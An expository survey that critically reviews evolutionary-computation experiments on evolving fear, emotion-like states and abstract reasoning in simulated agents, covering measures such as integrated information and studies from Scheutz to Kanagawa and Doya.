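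*A Long Term Proposal to Simulate Consciousness in Artificial Life* (Horton, Francis and Sußenburger, 2013) applies this argument to a capacity that is even harder to define. It proposes a world that favours agents that are more aware of their surroundings, and leaves aside whether such agents would have experiences. Each agent has a store of energy and dies when it runs out. Successful agents come to look for food when their energy is low and to reproduce only when it is high, so a single stored number serves much of the function of hunger. The researchers would then add more such variables and let the agents' use of them evolve. Matthias Scheutz's simulation, discussed in the next section, also relies on survival in a designed world.

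Implicit selection can also help explain why a capacity would evolve at all. John Long's robot tadpoles, described in the previous section, supported the idea that a stiffer tail improves swimming. But the team had decided in advance to reward good swimming, and Winfield quotes their admission that the experiment therefore doesn't show under what conditions backbones would have evolved. A world without a score could in principle help answer that question, if it contained the right conditions.

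The drawback is that agents with simpler solutions may survive just as well. Horton and colleagues tested their software on a small ecosystem of grass, sheep and wolves. The sheep did well with a controller that repeated a fixed sequence of actions and used no sensor input, so even prey animals had little need to be aware of anything in that world. Horton and colleagues also say they don't know what advantage consciousness gives an animal, which makes it hard to design a world where it would help. Their paper is a proposal, and they had not yet run any experiments of scientific interest.

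Simple worlds make this problem worse. Winfield points out that most test arenas in evolutionary robotics are static and have few features, whereas animals face changing seasons, varied terrain and other species. If a predator always comes from the same side, an agent can survive by always staying on the other side. The experimenter can vary the predator's route, appearance and timing to make such habits fail, but must first think of each shortcut, so implicit selection moves the designer's assumptions from the score into the world.

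### Measuring what happens inside the agent

If behaviour can come from the wrong cause, it is natural to look for a measure of the cause itself. Schossau, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems*, tried eight measures of an agent's network as additions to its task score. One of them, R, measures what an agent's internal state reveals about the world beyond what its sensors currently show:

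R = I(E : M | S)

E is the state of the environment, M is the agent's internal state, and S is its sensor readings. R is the average amount by which knowing M reduces uncertainty about E for someone who already knows S. R is above zero if, for example, a predator has gone behind a wall and the agent's internal state still depends on which way the predator went.

Schossau and colleagues used a task in which blocks fell diagonally and the agent had to catch small ones and avoid large ones. It needs memory, because the agent has to work out where a block is heading. Most populations selected on performance alone get stuck at about 80% of the maximum fitness, and only about 10% find an optimal solution. The researchers combined performance with one internal measure at a time:

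ω = 1.1^α · (κ/κ_max + 1)

Here ω is fitness, α is the number of blocks out of 80 that the agent handled correctly, κ is the value of the internal measure and κ_max is its theoretical maximum. The highest possible κ doubles an agent's fitness, which has about the same effect as seven more correct blocks, since 1.1⁷ is about 1.95. The bonus is meant to preserve useful mutations that do not yet affect behaviour. For example, a mutation that improves memory may not improve performance until a second mutation connects that memory to the motors. Without the bonus, the population can lose the first mutation by chance before the second appears.

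Five of the eight measures, including R, helped populations evolve better block-catching over 10,000 generations. The two most helpful were genotype length, which limits how large the network can grow, and the sparseness of the network's connections. Neither is much evidence of cognition, so a measure can evidently speed up the search without measuring the capacity. The benefits also depended on the task. Rewarding dense connections hurt block-catching but helped agents whose task was to produce bit sequences that were hard to compress, and rewarding sparseness had the opposite effects.

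Selecting on the internal measures alone was much less successful. In the bit-sequence task, they improved performance very little, if at all. Schossau and colleagues explain this in terms that apply directly to fear: an agent might represent an incoming threat, and so have a high R, but be eaten because it doesn't respond.

### Integrated information

Another of the eight measures was a simplified form of integrated information, written Φ. Roughly, Φ is the information that a network as a whole carries from one moment to the next, beyond what its parts carry separately. It comes from integrated information theory, whose supporters regard it as a measure of consciousness. Calculating Φ exactly is impractical for more than about two dozen neurons, because the program must compare every way of dividing the network into parts. The 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* can be divided in more than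 10⁴⁵⁷ ways.

In the maze experiment, Edlund and colleagues selected only on performance and measured Φ afterwards. Across the 64 runs, the rank correlation between Φ and final fitness was 0.94, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Joshi, Tononi and Koch (2013), in *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*, repeated the experiment with 126 new runs and got 0.79. The correlation over time within each run varied widely, with an average of 0.69.

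Joshi and colleagues found a more regular pattern in the lowest values of Φ. No animat at a given level of fitness fell below a certain minimum, and this minimum rose with fitness, so in this experiment good performance implied some complexity. They found no corresponding upper limit, so an animat could become more complex without getting any better at the maze.

Their neutral control shows that selection maintained both fitness and Φ. After 45,000 generations of ordinary evolution, they began choosing parents at random. Within 1,000 generations, the highest fitness fell from 91% to 0.03%, and Φ, which had reached 1.57 bits, fell to 0.12 bits in the fittest remaining animat.

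Even the minimum depends on the task. Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014) compared four versions of the block-catching game in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*. In the easiest, the animat had to catch blocks one unit wide and avoid blocks three units wide. Only the wide blocks could cover both of its sensors at once, so it could tell the two apart from a single sensor reading, although it still needed some memory to follow their movement. Animats reached perfect performance in 13 of 50 runs, and in 7 of those 13 they had a Φ of zero. In one lineage, performance jumped when Φ fell back to zero. In the hardest version, which required memory of at least three time steps, all eight runs that exceeded 90% performance produced animats with Φ above zero.

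This suggests that internal measures may be more useful for checking a designed world than for choosing parents. If a world is supposed to require memory and successful agents evolve without any, the experimenter knows the world has a shortcut. In the simulations in *How cognitive and environmental constraints influence the reliability of simulated animats*, for example, Φ evolved to lower values when an animat's success did not depend on interacting with others.

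Supporters of Φ can reply that integration is efficient. Albantakis and Tononi (2015), in *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change*, report that animats with high Φ outperformed others because they fitted more mechanisms into the same number of nodes and connections. *Consciousness* (2014), a defence of the theory behind Φ, acknowledges that a network without feedback, which has a Φ of zero, could reproduce the behaviour of one with feedback, but would generally need many more nodes.

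But the extra size is not always necessary. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (Hanson and Walker, 2019) shows that some systems with feedback have a counterpart without it that has the same number of internal states and moves between them in the same pattern. Only the binary labels of the states differ. The system with feedback has a positive Φ and its counterpart has a Φ of zero, so selecting for Φ would favour one of two agents that do the same things with the same amount of memory. Whether or not Φ measures consciousness, a high value is evidence of a certain kind of complexity and cannot by itself show that an agent has a particular capacity.

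More specific measures would have a similar weakness. An experimenter could select language-model agents for strong activity in the "afraid" pattern, one of the emotion patterns that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude. Agents in which that pattern was always active would score highest, even when there was nothing to fear.

### Selecting for how behaviour looks

People can recognise many things that they cannot define, so another option is an interactive genetic algorithm, in which a person looks at the candidates and picks the parents of the next generation. Bryant notes that this is most common in digital art and music. GenJam, a program that evolves jazz solos in this way, was still used in public performances more than ten years after its introduction. The method is slow because a program can score thousands of agents in the time a person takes to watch a few.

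Bryant used a record of human play, aiming for "visibly intelligent" behaviour, meaning behaviour that observers find appropriate to the agent's role. An elf in a game should shoot like an elf, even if some odd-looking method hits the target more often. To stop the legions guarding cities from wandering, Bryant played 12 games under a strict doctrine that kept each guard inside its city. This produced 12,000 examples, each pairing what a legion sensed with the move Bryant chose for it.

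The program used 11,000 of these examples to train the networks and kept the rest for testing. Before scoring a network, it adjusted the weights slightly towards Bryant's moves on a random sample of the training examples, and offspring inherited the adjusted weights. The program still chose the networks with the lowest pillage totals as parents, so the human examples influenced the variation available to selection but not the selection criterion.

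Without examples, the evolved legions chose a different move from Bryant's in 77% of the test cases. With 5,000 examples per generation, the figure fell to about 14%, and the guards stayed in their cities. Some of the remaining mismatches were not really errors, because two routes to the same place were often equally short and Bryant took the other one. A fitness function that directly rewarded agreement with Bryant would have penalised those moves too.

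With more examples per generation, the legions' behaviour looked better but their results got worse. Runs with many examples allowed about 6% of the possible pillage, compared with about 4% for runs with few, because staying put was a weaker strategy. When Bryant repeated the experiment with a doctrine that let guards step out to attack a single adjacent barbarian, imitation slightly improved the results. Bryant does not regard the worse results under the first doctrine as a failure, since a game for beginners needs opponents that play badly but look sensible.

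Training on the examples without evolution matched Bryant's moves slightly better than the combined method did, but was somewhat worse at preventing pillage. Imitation was therefore enough to produce the appearance, and evolution mainly improved play.

Relying on human judgement assumes that people can tell an agent that has the capacity from one that doesn't. This hardly matters to a game designer, who only needs a convincing display. Bryant argues that sufficiently sophisticated fakery can't be distinguished from real intelligence, and suggests testing whether observers can tell the agents from pieces moved by a hidden human player. Another suggestion is to count how often observers describe the agents in human terms. Neither test would tell an experimenter much about whether an agent has fear or only appears to, and the same difficulty arises when people judge emotional displays. Bryant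 also mentions that a hard-coded rule could have kept the guard legions in their cities, which would have looked the same to someone watching the game as legions that had learned to stay.

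## Experiments that evolved emotion-like responses

Since about 2001, researchers have evolved several populations of agents whose responses they call fear, anger or core affect. Most of these agents forage among predators or other dangers, as in the avoidance arena. Some designers supplied a circuit for the emotion and let evolution set its strength, while others evolved a whole network and then looked for something like fear.

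### Evolving the strength of a supplied circuit

*The Evolution of Simple Affective States in Multi-Agent Environments* (Scheutz, 2001) used implicit selection. Agents moved around a plane looking for food and water, and died if they ran out of either or collided with an obstacle or another agent. Those that reached maturity had up to four offspring, depending on their stored energy.

Each agent steered by adding up forces that drew it towards some objects and pushed it away from others. The first agents already had "hunger" and "thirst", connections that made food and water more attractive as their stores ran low. Scheutz also supplied two units that responded to near-collisions, one for obstacles and one for other agents. Each near-collision raised the matching unit's activity, which then faded. The weights from these units to the steering system started at zero, so the units had no effect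 until the weights mutated. After several near-collisions with one kind of object, an agent with a negative weight kept farther away from that kind, while an agent with a positive weight kept heading towards it.

Scheutz started each of 20 runs with 20 agents. After 100,000 time steps, or about 400 to 500 generations, 8 of the runs still had survivors. Scheutz labelled a sufficiently negative weight "fear" and a sufficiently positive one "anger", with a cutoff of about 0.5 (±0.1). Of the 16 average weights in the eight surviving groups, five met the cutoff for "fear" and three for "anger". Two groups had neither, and one combined fear of obstacles with anger at other agents.

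The result depends heavily on the cutoff. Eight weights have an absolute value above 0.4, but only five exceed 0.5 and three exceed 0.6. Scheutz warns that using a threshold to attribute emotional states is highly problematic, and suggests that speaking of degrees of influence may be better.

The evidence that the negative weights were useful is weak. Groups with stronger repulsion from other agents had more survivors (a correlation of 0.79), and so did groups with stronger repulsion from obstacles (0.66), but only four groups had a negative weight for agents and only three had one for obstacles. The weights may also have drifted away from zero by chance over hundreds of generations, and only a neutral control could show how far.

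The best argument for calling these states emotional is that they build up over repeated alarms and outlast each one. But Scheutz chose units with this property, and evolution determined only the direction and strength of their effect.

Parisi and Petrosino (2010) compared robots that had a supplied circuit with robots that lacked one. *The other half of the embodied mind*, a later article about this work, gives emotion much the same role as Arbib and Fellous do, that of helping an animal choose quickly between needs such as eating and escaping.

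*The other half of the embodied mind* (2011) describes simulated robots that looked for food in an arena where a predator sometimes appeared. One population had ordinary neural networks with a layer of internal units. The other population's networks also had an "emotional circuit", a few extra units that received signals from the predator sensors and influenced movement. These units became active only above a threshold and could stay active after the signal stopped. The threshold and the persistence both evolved. Robots with the circuit lived longer because they stopped foraging and fled as soon as the predator appeared, while the others were slower to switch. The circuit also helped in versions where the alternative to eating was drinking, mating, caring for offspring, or resting after an injury.

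This comparison shows that the extra units were useful, but not which of their features mattered. They made the network larger, gave it a direct route from the predator sensors and added a form of memory. To help find out which of these mattered, an experimenter could add the same number of ordinary units, or units with a threshold but no persistence. The article still concludes that the robots can be said to have emotions, and it treats an emotion as "felt" if it has a clear function in behaviour. LeDoux's distinction between conscious fear and the processes that control defensive behaviour counts against that second claim.

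### Evolving what agents find rewarding

Other experimenters evolved the reward function and left the behaviour to learning. In *Emergence of Emotional Appraisal Signals in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Sequeira, Melo and Paiva (2016) studied what information a learning agent should use besides its task reward. Each agent's genotype was a reward formula made of quantities such as how often the agent had visited a place, the value it had learned to expect from an action, and its estimated distance from a goal. The agents hunted prey on small grids and could not perceive everything relevant to the hunt. The researchers evolved the formulas by genetic programming, favouring those whose agents caught the most prey and using mutation and crossover to rearrange them.

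Sequeira and colleagues reduced the successful formulas to five signals:

- Fitness is the estimated task reward from taking an action.
- Value is what the agent expects from the action in the long run.
- Advantage compares the action with the best one available. If the best action is worth 10 and this one is worth 7, the advantage is −3.
- Predictability is the probability that the action leads to a particular next state.
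- Novelty reflects how rarely the agent has met its present state.

The researchers then tested the five signals in larger environments based on the game Pac-Man, where each agent's reward was a weighted sum of the signals. With suitable weights, agents did better than with the task reward alone. This shows that the signals are useful outside the hunting grids, but the test was fairly easy because the researchers searched for new weights in the new environments and one of the signals is an estimate of the task reward. The best weighted sum could therefore hardly do worse than the task reward.

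According to appraisal theories in psychology, emotions arise when people evaluate their situation, for example by how new or pleasant it is, how it affects their goals and whether they can cope with it. After the search, Sequeira and colleagues found that their signals resembled several of these evaluations, which is why the signals are labelled emotional. The search itself did not use appraisal theory, so the resemblance is some evidence that learning agents and people benefit from similar information. But the researchers chose the ingredients of the formulas, and most reinforcement-learning algorithms already compute much of the same information. An appraisal is also not yet an emotion, since an animal in a novel and unpredictable situation may become either frightened or curious.

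Herrera and Moffat (2005) built a model of appraisal into robots from the start. The robots evolved in a predator-and-prey scenario to anticipate outcomes, and the researchers cautiously described the robots' reactions as "apparently emotional".

A more direct test of whether fear evolves comes from Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*. Their prey and predators live in a world without a score. They die of hunger, old age or predation, and reproduce if they have enough energy. Each newborn has a network with random weights and must learn everything from this reward:

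r = w_eat · n + 0.01 · w_act · m + 0.1 · w_prey · s_prey + 0.1 · w_pred · s_pred

Here n is the amount eaten in the current time step and m is the strength of the agent's movement. The terms s_prey and s_pred measure how close the nearest visible prey and predator are, from 0 for none in range to 1 for contact. The four weights w start near zero, and offspring inherit them with small changes, so each can become positive or negative. For prey, Kanagawa and Doya define fear as a negative w_pred, which makes the sight of a nearby predator unpleasant in the sense that the agent learns to avoid it.

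In three of the five main runs, most prey evolved a negative reward for seeing predators (w_pred). In the other two, most evolved a positive one. Prey in those two runs also evolved a strong positive reward for seeing other prey. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that living in groups protected these prey enough that individuals had less need to avoid predators.

In one run of 10.24 million steps, the prey split into two lineages about halfway through. One mostly had positive values of w_pred and lived in larger groups. The other had negative values, was more solitary and turned away more sharply when a predator came close. This fearful lineage became the more numerous one between 8 and 9 million steps. The sign of the weight therefore corresponded to a difference in behaviour, which supports the label "fear" better than the sign alone would.

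Fear also varied with the danger. When Kanagawa and Doya gave the predators wider mouths, which made hunting easier, w_pred became more negative. When they replaced the predators with fixed pitfalls that took 10 units of energy from an agent, the weight for pitfalls became positive in all five runs that did not end in extinction. The agents evolved an attraction to the pitfalls, probably because uneaten food accumulated around them.

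Kanagawa and Doya conclude that active hunting probably matters for the evolution of fear. The pitfall result is weak evidence for this, because pitfalls differ from predators in more than one way: they don't move, they are often survivable, and they have food around them. Making pitfalls kill on contact, or keeping food away from them, would help to show which of these differences matters.

These agents also lack one feature of an emotion-like response, persistence after the trigger is gone. The fear term drops to zero as soon as no predator is in sensor range, and the network has no recurrent connections that could store a memory of one. A close encounter with a predator can change what an agent learns, but the agent cannot stay on guard for a minute afterward and then relax.

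### A "fear" input and a clock

In *Basic emotions and adaptation. A computational and evolutionary model*, Pacella, Ponticorvo and colleagues (2017) designed a task based on fear conditioning. A simulated robot, modelled on the child-sized humanoid iCub, looks at a board with 16 coloured circles and can press one button to store a circle or another to discard it. The robot should store every circle in a safe trial and discard every circle in a dangerous one. If it chooses the wrong action, it receives a simulated shock and loses a little time. The circles look the same in both kinds of trial, so the robot has to act on at least one to find out which kind it is in.

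Each population had 100 genotypes, and the program copied the top 20 for 5,000 generations. Besides vision, the networks had an input called "fear", which rises with the number n of wrong actions in the trial, and an input called "safety", which rises in the same way with correct actions. Most networks also had a clock:

fear = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − 0.625n))

clock = 1 / (1 + e^(4 − t/100))

The reward for a correct action at time step t, in a trial of 1,000 steps, is

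R = 1000 / (1 + e^(4 − t/100))

The reward for a correct action is the clock formula multiplied by 1,000, which gives 18 points at the start, 500 at step 400 and 953 at step 700. The clock input therefore always equals the fraction of the maximum reward that a correct action would earn, so a network with a clock only has to hold back while that input is low.

The table shows the best robots' final fitness and the average number of correct actions, out of 16, that they made per trial when Pacella and colleagues tested them afterwards.

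| Network | Clock | Fitness | Correct, safe trials | Correct, dangerous trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | Yes | 7.51 | 10.04 | 10.30 |
| Feedforward | Yes | 6.94 | 7.97 | 11.35 |
| Feedforward, trained with light and dark circles | Yes | 5.89 | 11.35 | 8.63 |
| Recurrent | No | 3.39 | 9.58 | 8.34 |
| Feedforward | No | −0.50 | 2.19 | 3.56 |

The clock seems to have helped the robot mainly with when to act, and much less with telling safe trials from dangerous ones. With a recurrent network but no clock, the robot made almost the same number of mistakes and only about 12% fewer correct choices than with both, but its fitness was less than half as high.

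Pacella and colleagues interpret the results as the evolution of fearful behaviour. They compare removing the clock to a brain lesion that disrupts an emotional response. The robots avoided danger even though no individual robot had encountered it before the test. In their view, this supports the idea that a basic emotional response needs no cognitive mediation, and counts against theories in which the brain constructs emotions from past experience.

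A simpler description is that the robot tries a few circles while little reward is at stake, checks which of the two inputs has risen, and treats the remaining circles accordingly once the reward is high. Pacella and colleagues describe much the same sequence, so the disagreement is about whether to call it fear. The task gives little reason to, because storing a dangerous circle carries the same penalty as discarding a safe one, and the two correct actions earn the same reward. The robots would have evolved in the same way if the experimenters had called the two kinds of trial "red" and "blue".

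The "fear" input doesn't track danger either, because it counts mistakes of both kinds. The feedforward robot with a clock wrongly discarded an average of 3.72 circles in safe trials but wrongly stored an average of only 0.74 in dangerous ones. At those averages, its fear input would end higher in a safe trial (about 0.34) than in a dangerous one (about 0.07).

These numbers also cast doubt on the published claim that robots begin by storing circles, as if they assumed the environment was safe. Between steps 500 and 550, even in safe trials, this robot discarded about two more circles than it stored. It seems to have sampled circles by discarding them, and to have done so fairly late.

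All five designs had the fear and safety inputs, so the experiment cannot show what these inputs added. Removing them would not help, because they are the robot's only information about whether an action was correct. A better experiment would replace them with a brief "right" or "wrong" signal after each action and test whether a recurrent network evolved its own lasting record of bad outcomes. In the actual experiment, the robots evolved a way to use a record that the designers had supplied.

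### Looking for fear inside evolved networks

If the designers don't build in a part labelled "fear", they have to find fear in the finished network. In *Spontaneous modular NeuroEvolution arising from a life/dinner paradox*, Godin-Dubois, Cussat-Blanc and Duthen (2021) evolved creatures with eyes, ears, a voice and two motors. They used ES-HyperNEAT, an extension of NEAT in which the genotype is a small network that computes the connections of a larger one from the positions of the larger network's neurons. The method also determines where those neurons go, so the experimenters fixed neither the number of neurons nor the wiring.

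Each creature had to find food in eight short scenarios, some of which included a predator, a harmless clone of the creature, or both. Its score in each scenario was:

- −e if the predator touched it
- 1 − d if it didn't reach the food
- 9e + 1 if it reached the food

Here e is the share of energy left and d is the distance to the food. Selection used the sum of these scores together with a reward for novel finishing positions. The penalty for capture is small compared with the reward for eating, although Godin-Dubois and colleagues describe it as heavy. With half its energy left, a creature gets 5.5 for reaching the food, −0.5 for being caught and at most 1 for staying away. Rushing for the food scores better on average than staying away if it succeeds more than one time in four. Unsurprisingly, some evolved creatures were bold.

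The researchers looked for fear by holding the best creature from each of 50 runs still in an empty arena and repeatedly showing it a predator or a clone. They defined a creature's fear response as the group of neurons that were significantly more active when the predator was present but not when the clone was, and they acknowledged that this definition was arbitrary. They found such a group in 43 of the 50 creatures.

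One creature had no predator group among its hidden neurons and took almost the same route to the food whether or not a predator was there. In another creature, the group made up 57% of the hidden neurons. When this creature met a predator, it stayed away from the food. The group's activity reached its maximum within about 50 steps and began to fall only near the end of the trial.

A group of neurons that merely detects predators, or that steers the creature around them, would also meet the definition. Godin-Dubois and colleagues recognised this and cut selected connections. When they disconnected the fearful creature's group from the colour red, which marks the predator, the group was less active and the creature ran for the food and was caught. When they disconnected noise, the creature calmed down sooner and did better than before. Cutting off noise had a significant effect in 35 of the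 43 creatures, and cutting off red had one in 16.

The lesions show that the predator group affected this creature's behaviour, but they are weaker evidence of an emotion-like state. Neurons chosen because they respond to a predator will usually respond less when they lose their information about it. The effect of the noise lesion also suggests that continuing sound kept the fearful creature's group active, so its long alarm may have been a reaction to a predator it could still hear. The test used to choose neurons was also less likely to include those with persistent activity, because a neuron that stayed active during the empty periods after a predator had gone would show a smaller difference between its activity with and without one.

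Hesp, Heerebout and Phaf (2021), in *Evolutionary computation for bottom-up hypothesis generation on emotion and communication*, looked for something more basic than fear: core affect, the positive or negative quality that many theories place at the centre of emotion. In earlier simulations, Heerebout and Phaf had found that activity in evolved networks oscillated faster near food than near predators. They proposed that groups of neurons compete for control of behaviour, and that fast oscillations make it easier for a different group to take over. This would help an eating agent switch to escape, while slower oscillations near predators would keep a fleeing agent from being distracted by food.

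The new study repeated the simulation with networks that had recurrent connections and weights that started at zero. Fitness was the agent's energy at death multiplied by its lifespan. After 10,371 generations, 41% of the final 22 agents oscillated, but only one oscillated at different frequencies for food and predators, twice as fast for food. That agent was the fittest, with a score of 1,915 compared with an average of 1,649.

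Hesp and colleagues take this as support for the earlier finding and suggest that mutations easily destroy the mechanism. The support is weak because the agents' random starting positions added luck to their scores, and the one agent with the frequency difference would have had a 1 in 22 chance of coming first even if the difference had no effect on fitness.

Their second simulation provides evidence against oscillations being a general code for good and bad. It began with copies of the fittest agent, placed in pairs that could signal to each other by scent. After 9,313 generations, 17 of the 36 pairs still oscillated, with an average fitness of 2,169, while the 19 that didn't averaged 4,740. The researchers attribute this to food and predators now occupying separate zones, so that agents rarely needed to switch quickly between approaching and fleeing. That is plausible, and they propose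 a test in which the zones overlap. But the second world still contained good and bad things to tell apart. If oscillations disappear when fast switching is no longer needed, they may only be a mechanism for switching.

### Emotion words in a negotiator's prompt

With language-model agents, a designer can supply an emotion by naming it. Long, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEmo*, evolved buyers that haggled with sellers over goods such as furniture and vehicles. At every turn, the program chose one of seven states (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise or neutral) and told the buyer's model that it felt that way. What evolved was mainly a table of probabilities for moving from each state to the next. If the two sides reached a deal, the buyer's score was proportional to

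b / (1 + log k)

where b is the share of the possible savings that the buyer obtained and k is the number of rounds. Without a deal the score was zero.

In one series of tests, buyers' savings rose from 11.4% after one iteration of evolution to 41.7% after five, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal rose from 90% to 100%. Buyers that stayed angry or disgusted throughout often got better prices than buyers with no emotional instruction, but negative emotions made negotiations more likely to fail, a trade-off that the evolved sequences largely avoided.

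Long and colleagues' results don't show how much the particular emotions mattered. They compared the evolved buyers with buyers that had one fixed emotion or none, but not with buyers whose emotions changed at random. When they varied how random the changes were, the most random setting gave savings of 41.5% and the most rigid one 18.1%. Sellers may therefore have conceded to variety or unpredictability as much as to a well-chosen sequence. The final tests used the same opponents as the evolution, so they don't show whether the sequences work on new ones.

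Long and colleagues evolved a schedule of emotional displays by selecting for cheap and quick deals. An instruction to feel angry may well change more than a model's wording, since Sofroniew and colleagues found internal emotion patterns in a Claude model, but Long and colleagues did not examine their model's internal states.

### How much each label depends on the designer

The table compares what the designers supplied in each experiment with what they left to evolution. The last column lists cases where the researchers looked for the labelled response and did not find it.

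| Experiment | Supplied | Left to evolution | Basis of the label | Cases without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues | Seven emotion words | Their order | The words | None possible |
| Pacella and colleagues | A count of mistakes called "fear" | How the network used it | The input's name, avoidance | None reported |
| Parisi and Petrosino | A circuit from the predator sensors | Its weights, threshold and persistence | The circuit's design, longer lives | None reported |
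| Scheutz | Near-collision units that fade slowly | The sign and size of two weights | A cutoff | 8 of 16 weights |
| Kanagawa and Doya | A reward term for seeing predators | Its sign and size | The sign, matching behaviour | Most prey in 2 of 5 runs |
| Sequeira and colleagues | The ingredients of a reward formula | The formula | Resemblance to appraisal theory | No count |
| Godin-Dubois and colleagues | A body, senses and a wiring method | The network | Neurons that respond to a predator | 7 of 50 creatures |
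| Hesp and colleagues | A layout with recurrent connections | The weights | Oscillation frequencies | 21 of 22 agents |

An emotion label depends just as much on the designer when the designer builds in less before evolution. Scheutz had to choose a cutoff, and Godin-Dubois and colleagues had to choose a rule for picking neurons. A different choice would have changed how much fear they found in the same evolved agents.

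It matters more whether the experiment could have failed to find the emotion. The negotiation experiment was bound to find anger in the buyers, because the word was in the prompt. Kanagawa and Doya also decided in advance what would count as fear, but evolution could produce the opposite, and did in two of five runs. Fear then increased when predators became better hunters, and fearful prey behaved differently from the rest. Their label is therefore the best supported of these, although it describes an inherited dislike of predators, not a lasting state.

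Parisi and Petrosino came closer to a lasting state by letting evolution set how long the alarm continued, but they built the alarm themselves. None of the eight experiments measured whether agents that had escaped a predator became more cautious in other ways, as the mouse does after seeing a hawk.

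## Experiments that evolved abstract reasoning

Suppose the agents in the earlier matching task have to judge whether two shapes have the same colour, and there are four possible colours. An agent can get a perfect score either by comparing the colours or by storing the answers for all 16 ordered pairs, so selecting parents by score doesn't favour either method.

Selection may still favour either the lookup table or the comparison for reasons that have little to do with abstraction. Early on it favours the table, because a population can build it one entry at a time and each correct entry raises the score, whereas a comparison may need several working parts before it helps at all. Later, copying errors favour the comparison because it needs fewer genes. If each gene has a 1% chance of mutating, a table of 16 genes reaches the offspring intact 85% of the time, and a comparison that needs only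 three genes does so 97% of the time. With ten colours, the table needs 100 genes and is copied intact only 37% of the time.

Testing with new colours can distinguish an agent that compares colours from one that looks up each pair in a table, but only if the experimenter chooses the pairs carefully. A fifth colour adds nine pairs, only one of which is a match, so an agent that presses "different" whenever its table has no entry gets eight of the nine right. If the experimenter shows new matches and mismatches equally often, that agent gets only half of them right, as it would by guessing.

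How agents receive the colours also matters. If each colour has its own sensor, the connections from a new colour's sensor have never affected the score, so even an agent that compares the four old colours correctly can't handle the fifth. If colours arrive as numbers, an agent can subtract one from the other and get zero for any match, including colours none of its ancestors saw. But by encoding colours as numbers, the designer has already done part of the abstraction.

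### Prey that use their senses more

Avida is a simulated world in which short computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for resources. It has no fitness function. *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence* (Wagner, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) used Avida to test whether predators lead to more intelligent prey. Prey had to collect ten units of food before reproducing. In 30 runs, mutation could produce an instruction for attacking other programs, so predators evolved alongside the prey. Another 30 runs had no predators.

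The researchers defined behavioural intelligence as the share of an organism's actions that depended on information from its sensors. After about 19,500 prey generations, this share averaged 9.4% with predators and 5.0% without. Scattering barriers around the world made no detectable difference.

Two further tests are more informative than this measure. When the researchers blinded the prey to food, those that had evolved with predators lost about 10% of their fitness, while the others lost almost nothing. The researchers also put the two kinds of prey together in new worlds without predators. Descendants of prey that had evolved with predators usually ended up in the majority, so living with predators had made the prey better at finding food. They won a median of 23.5 out of 30 contests, compared with 7 for the rest.

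Prey sometimes improved without using more information. Attack rates fell by about a third over the runs, including during long periods when the prey's use of their sensors hardly changed. Wagner and colleagues attribute this to "strategy chases", in which prey switch between strategies of similar complexity, such as zigzagging or hiding, some of which work better against the current predators.

An organism could do well on the measure of intelligence without abstract reasoning, simply by turning away whenever anything appears in front of it. Wagner and colleagues think that parts of the code for sensing and fleeing were reused for sensing and approaching food. This is a kind of transfer, but it took many generations of mutation and selection. The experiment does not show any single organism applying a relation from one kind of object to another.

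### Memory and relations

Memory brings an agent closer to abstraction, because comparing things seen at different times requires storing the first. In 2013, Lars Marstaller, Arend Hintze and Christoph Adami introduced R, the measure of internal representation described earlier, and found that it rose as networks evolved to sort falling blocks by size. A block's direction of movement is a relation between two successive positions, so a network that uses direction must combine information from both positions rather than rely on a single sensor reading.

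It may have done so with a longer table, though. An agent could store one response for "left sensor, then middle sensor" and an unrelated one for "middle, then right". Its R would still be high, since R doesn't depend on whether one operation handles every case. The successful block-catchers in this and the related experiments are good evidence for evolved memory. To show abstraction, they would have to handle blocks that are an unfamiliar size or fall at a new angle.

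### Evolved beliefs for a supplied reasoner

An experiment at Temple University started with agents that could already reason. In *Experiments in Advancing the Evolution of Artificial Animals*, Hahm (2025) used the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) to control simulated robots that looked for food. NARS works with explicit statements, each of which has one number for the proportion of evidence in its favour and another for the amount of evidence.

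The genotype was mainly a set of beliefs, each linking a situation and an action to a result. One belief, for example, amounted to "if food is near and I eat, my energy will be full". Mutation could add, remove or alter beliefs, using five actions and eight statements about the senses. These allowed roughly 300 beliefs, most of them false or useless. Two settings also evolved: how much evidence an agent needed to become confident, and how desirable a goal had to be for the agent to pursue it. Every agent had the same goals, full energy and reproduction.

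Hahm describes one genotype that produced the intended behaviour. The agent needs full energy to reproduce. To get it, the agent must eat when food is near and move closer when food is far away. If no food is in sight, it turns or moves. NARS deduces this sequence from five separate beliefs.

The fitness function was

F = B · L · (E/100) · (1 + N)

where B is how far the agent travelled from its birthplace, as a fraction of 20 metres and with a maximum of 1. L is the share of its life it spent looking at food, with more credit for closer food, E is the energy it ate (one full block of food holds 100) and N is its number of offspring. Because the terms are multiplied, an agent that found plenty to eat without leaving its birthplace would score zero.

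Hahm reports the first successful evolution of a NARS system, although neural networks that learned during their lifetimes performed better. NARS could not learn in these experiments, so the comparison is weak evidence about explicit reasoning in general.

Hahm supplied the abstract part, deduction, which works the same way for food, energy or anything else. Evolution only had to find useful beliefs for it to work on. The sensors also provided "food" as a ready-made symbol, so no agent had to recognise an unfamiliar object as edible. An agent that met a new edible object with its own symbol would have no belief about it and, with learning switched off, could not acquire one.

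### Puzzles with a new rule every time

Each of the small-agent experiments used one task for the whole run. ARC-AGI, a set of benchmarks that François Chollet began in 2019, avoids this by giving every puzzle its own rule. A puzzle typically shows two to five pairs of coloured input and output grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output, then apply it to a new input. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, with ten possible colours.

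People can solve most of these puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the first version's private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. At least two untrained members of the public solved each puzzle in the harder second version, ARC-AGI-2.

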